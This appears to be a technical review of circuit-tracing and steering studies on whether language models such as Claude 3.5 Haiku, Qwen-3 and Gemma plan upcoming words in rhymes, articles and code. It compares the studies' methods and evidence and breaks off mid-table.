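Error terms can hide the computation that a researcher wants to see, because they affect other nodes but the graph doesn't show what produced them. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling its capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why it refused.

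A transcoder may also lack a feature for the relevant concept. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned a word that the transcoder had no feature for. So a planning feature that passes an intervention test is good evidence of planning, but a graph without one is weak evidence that the model didn't plan.

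By default, the graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues discovered this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A plan that worked by suppressing unsuitable words could be similarly hard to find from a single prompt.

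Because attention is frozen, the graph does not show why a head attended to a particular position. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended there because the name had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

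This is a serious limitation for couplets, because both planning and late retrieval depend on attention. When Qwen-3 attends to the first line to retrieve the rhyme, the features that trigger this act by changing the attention weights, so no edge in the graph can represent their effect. A graph can show that the rhyme reached the second line from "fright", but not why the model retrieved it at that point. Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to establish the effect of these features.

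The labels depend on human judgement and can be wrong. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature on every pair of numbers below 100. Such a complete check isn't possible for most words. In a planning study, a feature labelled "accountant" might instead respond to money or office work, and its effect on the word "an" would then support a different conclusion.

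Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, although many features promoted the word in some contexts. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. Grouping features by hand works around this problem on a single prompt but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

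Each graph explains one output token on one prompt. The weights between features partly carry over to other prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues used them to describe how the model adds small numbers in general. In less restricted text, many pairs of features with large weights between them are never active together, so the model doesn't use those connections. Showing that a model plans regularly still requires graphs for many prompts, or interventions on features that an automatic rule can find.

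### The assumptions behind a causal claim

A successful intervention shows that changing a feature changes the output. Whether this supports the researcher's explanation depends on further assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers must state these assumptions. It borrows the idea of identification from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the conditions under which their data would reveal it.

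For sparse features, Lin and Liu list four assumptions:

- the features match the units that the model itself uses, and are not just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations
- each feature cannot be broken down into simpler ones
- each feature stands for a single concept
- the features include everything that is causally relevant

Steering a feature successfully doesn't establish any of them, and there is evidence against the first two. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues, in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Features in the larger autoencoder could also be broken down into combinations of simpler ones.

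Lin and Liu want researchers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and which strategy supports it. The main text should then list the assumptions, test at least one or say what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption were false. For example, researchers who claim that an "accountant" feature leads a model to write "an" would have to assume that the feature represents the noun and not just the topic of finance. They could test this by checking whether the feature is weaker in sentences about finance that lead to "a banker".

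Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including the one by Dunefsky and colleagues, to show that the problem is common. None had a section on identification assumptions. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so these numbers don't measure how common the practice is.

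They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had such a section. This adds little evidence, because the two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, not the main text where the section would appear. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions.

The argument doesn't depend on these counts. Ameisen and colleagues already discuss frozen attention, missing features and unfaithful mechanisms at length as limitations. Lin and Liu propose attaching such limitations to particular claims, so readers could see which conclusions fail if, for example, the transcoder has no feature for an alternative plan.

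### Circuits made of neurons

Tracing circuits without transcoders avoids some of these assumptions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own neurons as the nodes of the graph. Because this method doesn't involve reconstruction, the graph has no error terms, and researchers don't have to train an additional network for each model.

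Neurons looked unsuitable in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this step and needed about a hundredth as many nodes. They also scored each neuron's contribution with a more accurate method, which freezes the attention weights and other nonlinearities, much as Ameisen and colleagues do, and needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten.

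Researchers tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They first kept the neurons in the circuit and set all the others to their average activations, which should preserve the preference. Then they set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should remove it. With about 200 neurons, the results were close to ideal on both tests and as good as with features from sparse autoencoders. In another experiment, small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer.

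Ameisen and colleagues viewed neurons less favourably. Both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on their measures, which included how easily people or models could interpret each unit. This finding is compatible with Arora and colleagues' result, because a circuit can be small and still consist of neurons with several meanings. Arora and colleagues' result also comes from comparing neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with cross-layer transcoders.

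Using neurons instead of transcoders would make it easier to compare planning across model families, since Hanna and Ameisen found no suitable transcoders for similarly capable models outside Qwen-3. But subject-verb agreement is an easier case than "an accountant", because the subject has already appeared when the model chooses the verb. To find a plan, researchers would have to recognise neurons that represent a word the model has not yet written, which is difficult when neurons are polysemantic. Because attention is frozen, the scores still cannot show why a head attended to the cue word.

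## What circuit tracing has found about planning

### The rhyme word at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the word "rabbit" in the carrot couplet back to a group of features at the newline token, which were active before the model wrote any of the second line.

In the graph, features at the end of "grab it" activate features for the rhyme sound. The rhyme features activate features at the newline for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then strengthen features at the last position that promote "rabbit" as the output. Other features promote words with an "ab" sound, like the one in "grab".

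The candidate features are also active outside planning. A similar feature for "green", which Lindsey and colleagues found in another poem, is active on that word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. Hanna and Ameisen observed the same in Qwen-3, where planning features seem simply to represent a word. These features count as a plan only because they are active before the word appears and affect what the model writes.

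To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted "green" at one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the newline. They presumably left the original intermediate words in place, since they describe rewriting the whole line as a further experiment. If so, the newline features affect the rhyme even when the words leading up to it stay the same.

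Inserting a finished word at the cue had no effect, apparently because Haiku reads such a word only from the newline. In most open models, the cue word is the best place to redirect a rhyme, but those interventions work differently. Patching or steering the cue changes its sound, and the model can still work out a new ending from that.

Next, the researchers traced an intermediate word, "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in its graph, where they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". A comparison suits this ending because hunger can be like a rabbit but can't be one. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited the other candidate, and the new line ended in "a powerful habit", as Nainani and colleagues recount. Hunger can be a habit, so that line doesn't need "like". The "rabbit" features thus influence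 both the rhyme and an earlier word that fits it, which is what backward planning requires.

Lindsey and colleagues also let the model rewrite the entire line under each intervention, and used 500 samples to estimate how often each ending occurred. They then inserted "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. If there were 50 trials, two per poem, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 81%.

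Some of the printed examples lead up to the inserted word better than others. After a first line about boxes of books, the model wrote of stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". After a line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." But a limerick about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted. One line printed for the "rabbit" insertion ends with the related phrase "a timid hare" instead of "rabbit".

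The 70% measures how often Haiku could use a word inserted at the newline, not how often it plans. The researchers found naturally occurring features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The inserted words also didn't have to rhyme, so the model sometimes gave up the rhyme to use them. The carrot couplet remains the best evidence of planning, because the researchers found the plan before they changed it and traced its effect on both "like" and "rabbit".

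### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and began with planning only one word ahead. In each of three tasks, a function word must agree with a content word that follows it.

| Task | Example | Size of dataset | Less common form |
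|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | 458 (353 "a", 105 "an") | "An": recall above 0.8 only from 14 billion parameters |
| is/are | Five dogs, four leave, "now there" → "is 1" | 360 | "Is": perfect recall from 8 billion parameters |
| el/la | A Spanish description of an octopus → "el pulpo" | 411 (223 "el", 188 "la") | "La": recall never above 0.6 |

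Recall for a given form is the share of examples needing that form in which the model chose it. The a/an set contains 108 professions and 350 other nouns. A Claude model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers removed or rewrote vague ones. They put one completed example before each test sentence because the models otherwise didn't predict an article next. A program generated the is/are questions from pairs of numbers and ten kinds of animal.

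All the models had high recall of "a", but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, achieved this by always choosing "a". Recall of "an" rose steadily in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. In summary, Hanna and Ameisen say that models succeed consistently only from 14 billion parameters, but the 8-billion model already chose reliably between "is" and "are".

Some of the errors on "an" may not be failures to plan. A model that completes the example with "a bookkeeper" has chosen an article that suits its noun, but the scoring counts it as wrong. To check how often the models favoured the intended noun, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article. With the right article, models above 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun in over 80% of cases. The best models still wrote it in 30 to 40% of cases when given the wrong article, as in "a accountant". This suggests that the models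 often, but not always, strongly favoured the intended noun.

In the attribution graphs for "an", features for the planned noun activate features that promote the article. To find features for the planned word automatically, the researchers searched those active on "is", the last word of the prompt. They counted a feature if it promoted the planned word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most.

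Setting these features to zero in examples that a model had got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in examples that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a".

### Why removing a plan for "a" changes so little

English uses "a" far more often than "an", so a model with no information about the coming noun should output "a". A model therefore needs a plan mainly to output "an".

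Suppose that without a plan, the score for "a" is 3 points higher than the score for "an". If we consider only these two tokens, the softmax function gives "a" a probability of 95%. If a plan for "accountant" raises the score of "an" by 5 points, the probability of "an" becomes 88%, and deleting the plan reduces it to 5%. If a plan for "therapist" instead raises the score of "a" by 2 points, the probability of "a" rises from 95% to 99%, so deleting this plan lowers it by only 4 percentage points.

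The model in this example plans in both cases, but an experimenter would notice only the plan for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found roughly equal numbers of planning features for the two articles, which fits this explanation. The small effect on "a" therefore doesn't show that the model plans only for nouns that begin with a vowel, and high recall of "a" isn't evidence of planning either.

The effect on "an" depends on other features responding. When the researchers froze those features, multiplying the planning features harmed performance as often as it helped. As a control, they also intervened on random features active at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally lowered performance, and multiplying them never improved it. This shows that not every large disturbance produces "an". A stricter control would have inserted features for a different noun and checked whether the article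 changed to match.

The researchers ran a similar experiment in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". The measure word depends on the noun that follows. Across ten sentences, the researchers replaced one sentence's planning features with another's. The smallest model then chose the expected measure word in about 20% of cases, and the largest in 52%. When the other features were frozen, leaving only the direct effect, the effect was about half as large. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may explain why so much of the effect was direct. Ten sentences are too few to show how common this planning is, but the experiment shows that it isn't limited to English articles.

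Results were much weaker on the Spanish task, where the models had few planning features and changing those features had little effect. Some of the features responded to the English word for the object, although only the Spanish noun has a grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese.

### Why small models write "there are 1 dog"

A model can make this mistake even when it can do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb and let the models write the number. Every model gave the right number after the correct verb, and the small models still did so all or nearly all of the time after the wrong one, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The small models can solve the problem by the time they write the number, but they don't use the answer to choose the verb. "Are" is the natural default because most of the remainders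 are greater than one.

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, by contrast, often changed the number to agree with a wrong verb they were given, writing "1" after "is" even when several animals remained. Their sensitivity to agreement helps them when they choose the verb themselves, but makes them less accurate when they are given the wrong one.

In the a/an task, the smallest models had few active planning features in any example. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many in the examples they got right and far fewer in those they got wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both. The medium-sized models therefore seem to have a partly developed mechanism that they don't always activate. Multiplying the activations of the few active features often corrected the article, which suggests that the later part of the circuit was already in place.

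Training may do little to encourage small models to plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during pre-training a model always sees the correct preceding text. If it assigns too little probability to "an", training penalises it for that one token, but the text still supplies "an" before "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs would have to continue from its own mistakes, which might encourage it to plan. They haven't tested this. When they compared ordinary base and instruction-tuned models, neither type was better overall. Base models were slightly better at "an", and instruction-tuned models were much better at "is", perhaps because instruction tuning includes more mathematics.

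Even in the larger models, a feature for a noun is not enough to produce "a" or "an". In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen took planning features from the a/an task and activated them while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the features don't promote articles directly. It also shows that a planned noun's effect on the words before it depends on context. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the grammar already calls for an article, so the model only has to choose which one. In a story, "the accountant" or "her accountant" would be just as acceptable, so the words before the noun may still have fit it even when they didn't include "a" or "an".

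### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

To study couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 of the lines. Each model then wrote the second lines. Hanna and Ameisen traced the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. The graphs suggested that, late in the second line, the models look back for the rhyme.

Because the graphs treat attention as fixed, the researchers tested this by intervening on two groups of features. Line-end features are active just before a line break, and near-end features are active two to four tokens before one. All the couplets rhymed before the interventions, so the baseline rhyme rate is 100%.

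| Intervention | Effect in models above 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Strengthen line-end features early in the second line | The line ends early |
| Reverse line-end features after the second line is complete | The line continues far beyond its normal length |
| Reverse line-end features at the end of the first line | Fewer than 20% of couplets rhyme |
| Strengthen near-end features early in the second line | A rhyme appears more than two tokens early |
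| Reverse near-end features throughout the second line | Fewer than 20% of couplets rhyme |

When the researchers strengthened the near-end features by multiplying them by 5, models sometimes rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the features by multiplying them by −5, the text remained fluent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the loss of rhyme.

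The researchers then looked for the attention heads involved and picked the five whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they reversed the near-end features. Without changing any features, they redirected this attention to the start of the text, where heads often attend when there is nothing useful to retrieve. The rhyme rate fell far below 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 points higher than when they reversed the near-end features. These heads carry part of the rhyme information, so other heads or routes must carry the rest.

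The features at the end of the first line represent sounds, often only part of a sound each. For "stayed", one feature represents the vowel and another the final "d". Hanna and Ameisen had to find these features with a rough rule based on short tokens that share a vowel or a consonant, which they estimate misses many. To redirect a rhyme, they multiplied the original features by −3 and another couplet's features by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if words that share only a vowel also count.

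Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, though a model that only looks the rhyme up late would respond in the same way.

Steering also changed the intermediate words. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than lines resampled with more randomness. In the two smallest models, steering changed the wording no more than resampling did. The rhyme features must therefore influence the larger models before the last word, but by the licensing test, these changes don't prepare for the new rhyme.

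Haiku and Qwen-3 thus differ in which features are active at the line break. Haiku had features for complete words, and "rabbit" affected the choice of "like". Qwen-3's features there mostly represent sounds, which constrain the phrasing of the next line much less. The difference may come from the models' size or training, but the studies also used different transcoders, and Lindsey and colleagues examined their main couplet in much greater detail. A planning feature that occurs in only some couplets would be easier to miss in an average over 100 of them.

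### Plans that cover only a short phrase

A few of the Qwen3-14B graphs contain features for a particular upcoming word, which Hanna and Ameisen call "say X" features. In one couplet, a "say night" feature was active before the model finished the phrase "in the night". Such features could be plans that cover only a few words instead of a whole line.

The researchers tested them outside poetry, on fragments of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They chose this neutral text because the models were unlikely to have strong plans of their own there. For each model, they took the ten words with the most "say X" features and set the features to three, five or seven times their original values. They then asked three questions about each continuation:

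- Did the word X appear?
- Was the text coherent up to that point?
- Had the model changed the preceding words to suit X?

A program answered the first question. A Claude model judged coherence, and it agreed with the researchers on 80 of 100 checked examples. Claude's answers to the last question were unreliable, so the researchers answered it themselves for 100 examples per model.

In one story, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "say night" features active, she "saw a cat in the night". In another continuation, steering towards "dream" produced "a recurring dream". The second example is more convincing evidence of planning because "recurring" fits only a limited number of nouns, while "in the" can come before almost any place or time.

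Larger models produced X more often and adapted the preceding words more often, but their text was no more coherent. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions. Strong steering could make a model write the target word where it didn't belong, or write only that word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may promote common phrases that end in the target word. A model could then produce "in the night" because it has learned the phrase as a unit, without working out which words would lead to "night". This still meets their definition of planning if the feature for "night" causes the model to write "in the", but it is a much simpler ability than composing a new line around a rhyme. They also say that their uncertainty about these features is rather high.

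### Planning and improvisation in code

Code offers more opportunities to find plans, because an early choice often makes sense only given what comes later. Nainani and colleagues searched for plans in Gemma-2-2B with their subtraction test, which counts a feature as planning if it meets two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, is that a later token is among those the feature's output vector promotes most. The second, precursor influence, is that subtracting the vector early removes that token and changes the words before it. A feature that meets the first criterion but matters only immediately before the later token counts as improvisation.

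Testing every feature at every position would be impractical, because 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 token positions make roughly 42 million combinations (the paper prints 4.2 million). Nainani and colleagues therefore first reduce each prediction to a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 features at particular positions. They keep the features that promote a later token, group those that promote the same token at the same layer and position, and subtract each group together. Groups contain about 50 features on average.

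This procedure found planning in 13 of 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves correctly, and improvisation in 11. It was inconclusive on the other 36, so the results don't show how often the model plans when it writes code.

One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The solution needs a comma after the list's name, followed by an instruction to sort by element 1 (Python counts from 0). While the model was predicting the comma, features were already promoting the "1", which came eight tokens later. When the researchers subtracted these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and never gave the sorting instruction. The comma is useful only if something follows it, so it fits the planned code.

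Another task was to compute the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model normally uses the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Features promoting the "2" in that formula were active before the model wrote the opening bracket. With these features subtracted, the model attempted a recursive solution and failed the tests.

The features in these two results might represent the instructions rather than a plan. The sorting task is to sort by the "second value", and a feature that promotes "1" might represent that phrase. Removing it could deprive the model of the information about what to sort by, even if the model had not yet planned any code. In the tetrahedral task, the earliest such feature was active on the word "find" in the task description, more than 160 tokens before the formula. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the later token is in the prompt, but a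 feature could still represent something that the prompt expresses in other words. Their strongest evidence for planning is therefore that the comma and the bracket changed appropriately, not just that the later number disappeared.

The researchers also ran the base version of Gemma-2-2B on the 24 tasks. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the six failures were unrelated to planning, all of them would fall among the planning tasks about 1.3% of the time. However, planning tasks may just be harder, and the instruction-tuned model's perfect score was guaranteed because the researchers selected tasks it could solve.

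The base model sometimes planned for the wrong thing. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct formula. On a task about arranging digits into the largest possible number, the instruction-tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned to use Python's "max" function. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The examples support this for particular tasks, but they are too few to explain the whole difference between the models.

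The same procedure found only improvisation in Gemma-2-2B's "crunchy habit" couplet. Since Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only half of their poems, one couplet is weak evidence that Gemma-2-2B, unlike Haiku, doesn't plan its rhymes. In code, however, Gemma-2-2B met the criteria for planning, which suggests that planning depends on the task as well as the model.

### A partial replication in small models

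Jacopin tried to reproduce the effect of inserting features at a particular position, using cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts were nearly complete four-line poems, because Gemma never rhymed when given only one line. With an opening couplet to set the pattern, it rhymed 78% of the time.

Jacopin tested 136 combinations of a prompt and a new rhyme on Gemma. In 95 of them (70%), the inserted word was most likely when the insertion came at the last token of the prompt. But the word's probability reached 10% in only nine combinations, and it stayed below one in a million in 98. So in at least 57 of the 95 apparent successes, the probability never reached one in a million. The insertion had its largest effect at the last token in those cases, but the effect was too small to show that the model changed its rhyme.

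The paper's appendix says that this 70% matches the result for Haiku, but the two numbers measure different things. Haiku's is the share of lines that ended in the inserted word. The effect in Haiku also occurred at a different location, the newline.

Jacopin also looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme. In one Gemma prompt, the head that responded most to the intervention reduced its attention to an earlier position from 32% to 27%. According to the settings in the appendix, this position is the cue word "about". But inserting the new word there had left that word's probability at roughly one in 20 million. The head may help retrieve the original rhyme, but the experiment doesn't show that it carries the new one to the output.

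The paper proposes that a model can search for a rhyme with 16 layers but needs more to commit to one. The main evidence is a comparison of Llama, which has 16 layers, with Gemma, which has 26, but the models also differ in training and design. When Jacopin skipped layers 22 to 25 in Gemma, the model produced no rhymes in ten couplets, compared with two in ten when it used all its layers. This difference could easily be chance. The revised paper treats the depth requirement as a hypothesis.

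### Do plans and facts use different mechanisms?

Jacopin claims more broadly that the models store facts and plans in different forms. On this view, a fact such as the capital of France corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, while a planned rhyme consists of sparse features that act through attention heads. The evidence is that a steering vector could change a fact, but only interventions on transcoder features redirected a rhyme.

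These results don't establish the difference. An intervention on a transcoder feature also adds a vector to the residual stream. If this changes the rhyme, some direction in the residual stream controls it, and the other methods either didn't find that direction or didn't use it effectively. The strict scoring and the position of the intervention may explain that failure, since Maar and colleagues did redirect rhymes with vectors. They also report planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku.

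The other evidence comes from attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B. Jacopin found five heads that recurred in more than one rhyming prompt, and none was among the ten most important heads for recalling facts. But the model has 512 heads, so five picked at random would have a 91% chance of including none of those ten. The lack of overlap is therefore almost no evidence of separate mechanisms. In one rhyming prompt, the head that responded most was also the most important head for factual recall.

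The recurring rhyme heads are in earlier layers than the factual ones, at 46% of the model's depth on average compared with 80%. This is a better reason to suspect a difference, although it comes from a handful of rhyming prompts and 89 pairs of factual prompts. Jacopin hypothesizes that factual recall depends mainly on MLPs and planning on attention, but did not measure what the MLPs contribute to rhyming.

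## Whether the intermediate words prepare for the ending

Backward planning is harder to show than forward planning because it requires evidence that the model chose the intermediate words to suit the ending. The studies disagree mainly about backward planning. Maar and colleagues report that steered lines lead up to their new rhymes in all 23 models they tested, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Hanna and Ameisen tested those two Qwen models and found that steering changed the intermediate words but did little to make the new rhyme more likely.

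### How much the words change

Gemma2-9B normally writes "And stood for years, enduring every trick" as the second line of the couplet about a house of "reddish brick". When steered towards -ain, it writes "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". The original line has eight tokens if each word and the comma count as one.

Maar and colleagues give the model the unsteered couplet twice, once with the steering vector and once without. After each token of the second line, they compare the next-token probabilities from the two runs. Both runs process the same text, so any difference comes from the vector and not from words that steering changed earlier in the line.

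Their simplest measure is the share of positions at which the most likely next token changes. In the brick couplet, the prediction after "enduring" changes from "every" to "sun". If the prediction after "every" also changes, from "trick" to "strain", and the other six stay the same, the share is two out of eight, or 25%.

A second measure uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the whole distribution into account. If P(w) is the probability of token w without steering and Q(w) its probability with steering, then

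D(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)]

D is zero if the distributions are identical. It grows when steering takes probability away from tokens that the model would otherwise favour. Suppose that, after "enduring", the unsteered model gives "every" 70% and "sun" 5%, steering swaps these two values, and the remaining 25% doesn't change. Then

D = 0.70 ln 14 − 0.05 ln 14 = 1.72

Maar and colleagues count the positions where D is greater than 1. For N couplets, with T_i tokens in the second line of couplet i, their score is

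F = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_j 1[D(P_ij‖Q_ij) > 1]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two measures can disagree. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma3-27B from -ee to -ight, the most likely token after the opening word "Now" changed from "it" to "all", but the divergence stayed below 1. At a comma in the same line, the top token also changed, and the divergence was above 1.

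They also record how much of the line remains after the first change, which is a quarter in the brick couplet. Hanna and Ameisen measure something similar by letting the model write both lines freely and counting the tokens before the lines diverge, which is six for the brick lines. For comparison, they resample lines at a temperature of 1, so the model draws each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. They count steering as changing the wording only if it shortens the shared opening more than this randomness does, as it did in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

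Maar and colleagues' scores include the position that predicts the target word itself, so a model that uses the rhyme only at that position would still score one in eight on the brick line. Only changes at earlier positions suggest that the model used the rhyme before then.

Larger and instruction-tuned models generally had higher scores, though where the first change occurred depended much less on size. The base Gemma2 models had unusually high divergence but not correspondingly high scores on the other measures. Maar and colleagues suspect that the fixed threshold of 1 suits some models better than others. The strength of the steering may also differ between models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin repeated this kind of steering and found that the difference vector had a length of 4.0 in Llama-3.2-1B and 116.1 in Gemma-2-2B. These lengths aren't directly comparable because activations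 also differ in length between models, but multiplying every vector by 1.5 may not disturb every model equally.

### Why changed words may not prepare for anything

Another experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* is a clear example of an intervention that greatly changes a line without making its words prepare for the ending. Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline after the third line of a poem, so Gemma-2-2B had to write the whole fourth line. At that newline, he suppressed features for the poem's "-out" rhyme and inserted a feature for "around". The model then began 703 of 720 lines with "around", compared with none of 720 without the intervention.

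The rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the poem's "about". Such a line shares no opening words with the original and would score very high on a count of changed words. It also meets the condition in Nainani and colleagues' definition that at least one intermediate word change, but it would probably fail their further condition that the later word disappear.

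Jacopin's results show no clear effect on the rhyme. Excluding lines that ended in the inserted word itself, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme family rose from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin's first count, which included those lines, rose from 21 to 38 out of 720.

Early changes are also not always useful. Maar and colleagues saw models write a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally end. When they looked only at couplets that models rhymed reliably, lines that changed earlier did not rhyme better.

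To show preparation, an experimenter has to compare how well the old and new words lead to the new ending. Let w be the original intermediate words, w′ the steered ones, r the new rhyme family, and c everything else that can influence the model's choice of the last word. The steered words prepare for the rhyme if

P(r | w′, c) > P(r | w, c)

The regeneration test and the licensing test both estimate probabilities of this kind. They differ in c, and this difference could explain much of the disagreement.

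### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues remove everything that could tell the model which rhyme to use, apart from the intermediate words:

1. Let the model write second lines, with or without steering.
2. Delete the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second.
3. Let the model write a new last word.
4. Count how often this word belongs to the intended rhyme family.

The steering vector is added to a token in the first line, so deleting that line also removes the steering. In the brick couplet, the model would then have to continue "And stood for years, enduring every", and it might well write "storm", which doesn't rhyme with "brick". After "And stood for years, enduring sun and", it would very probably write "rain". The steered line would then pass the test and the original would fail.

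Some regenerated words will belong to the intended family by chance. Maar and colleagues estimate this chance level from how often the new word falls into each of the other families. Each family is used as the intended one in turn, so the comparison, averaged over all families, doesn't favour those with many common words, such as -ight.

All the models scored above chance on unsteered lines. Planning could explain this, but so could the shared subject of the two lines, since a poem about a dark forest may lead to "night" without any plan.

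The steered lines are better evidence because the first line and its subject still belong to the old rhyme. But the words in steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as the words in unsteered lines led to their own rhyme. In Gemma3-27B, the rates were also similar within each rhyme family. Restricting the test to first lines whose last word is a single token in every model made little difference.

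If a model looked back for the rhyme only when the rhyme was due, steering would not change the intermediate words, and those words would lead to the new rhyme only at chance level. This result counts against that explanation, so the steered rhyme must affect at least some of the words before it in the models that Maar and colleagues tested.

The test doesn't show how many words it affects, because Maar and colleagues always cut the line just before the last word. A few stock phrases could produce a high score. Suppose that 30% of lines end in a phrase like "sun and rain", whose first words bring back the rhyme 90% of the time, and that the other 70% of lines do so only at a chance level of 5%. The overall rate is

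0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%

This is six times the chance level, even though most of the lines contain no preparation at all.

At least one printed example shows longer preparation. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, and "bathed in a golden" leaves few natural endings other than "light".

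### The licensing test

Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line in the prompt. They steer Qwen-3 by changing rhyme features at the end of that line, and save both the original second line and the steered one. Then they remove the last word from each and let the model complete it, once with the steering and once without. This gives four combinations:

| | After the original words | After the steered words |
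|---|---|---|
| With steering: ends in the new rhyme | About as often as after the steered words | About as often as after the original words |
| Without steering: ends in the original rhyme | Nearly 100% | Nearly 60% |

If the steered words prepared for the new rhyme, the model should produce it more often after them than after the original words. With steering, the two rates were similar, and both were probably about 40% in the largest models. About 40% of the steered lines had the new rhyme, and giving the model its own steered words under the same steering should reproduce the last word of each line, because Hanna and Ameisen always take the most likely token.

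The results without steering are harder to interpret. The model produced the original rhyme less often after the steered words, as we would expect if those words suited that rhyme less well. But Hanna and Ameisen used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, so the original words were almost certain to lead to a rhyme again. They point out that this inflates the figure of nearly 100%.

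The selection might explain the whole difference. Qwen3-14B normally rhymes about 60% of its couplets, close to the rate after the steered words. Any newly written second line might bring back the original rhyme about that often, whether or not it was written under steering. To check this, an experimenter could resample second lines without steering, cut off their last words, and complete them in the same way.

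Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning, but they don't rule out a weak effect. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered words made the new rhyme slightly more likely and the original rhyme slightly less likely, as expected if the models plan.

### Why the tests give different answers

Maar and colleagues' definition accepts a slighter preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's does, and the experiments differ in almost every detail:

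| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line when the model chooses the last word | Deleted | Kept |
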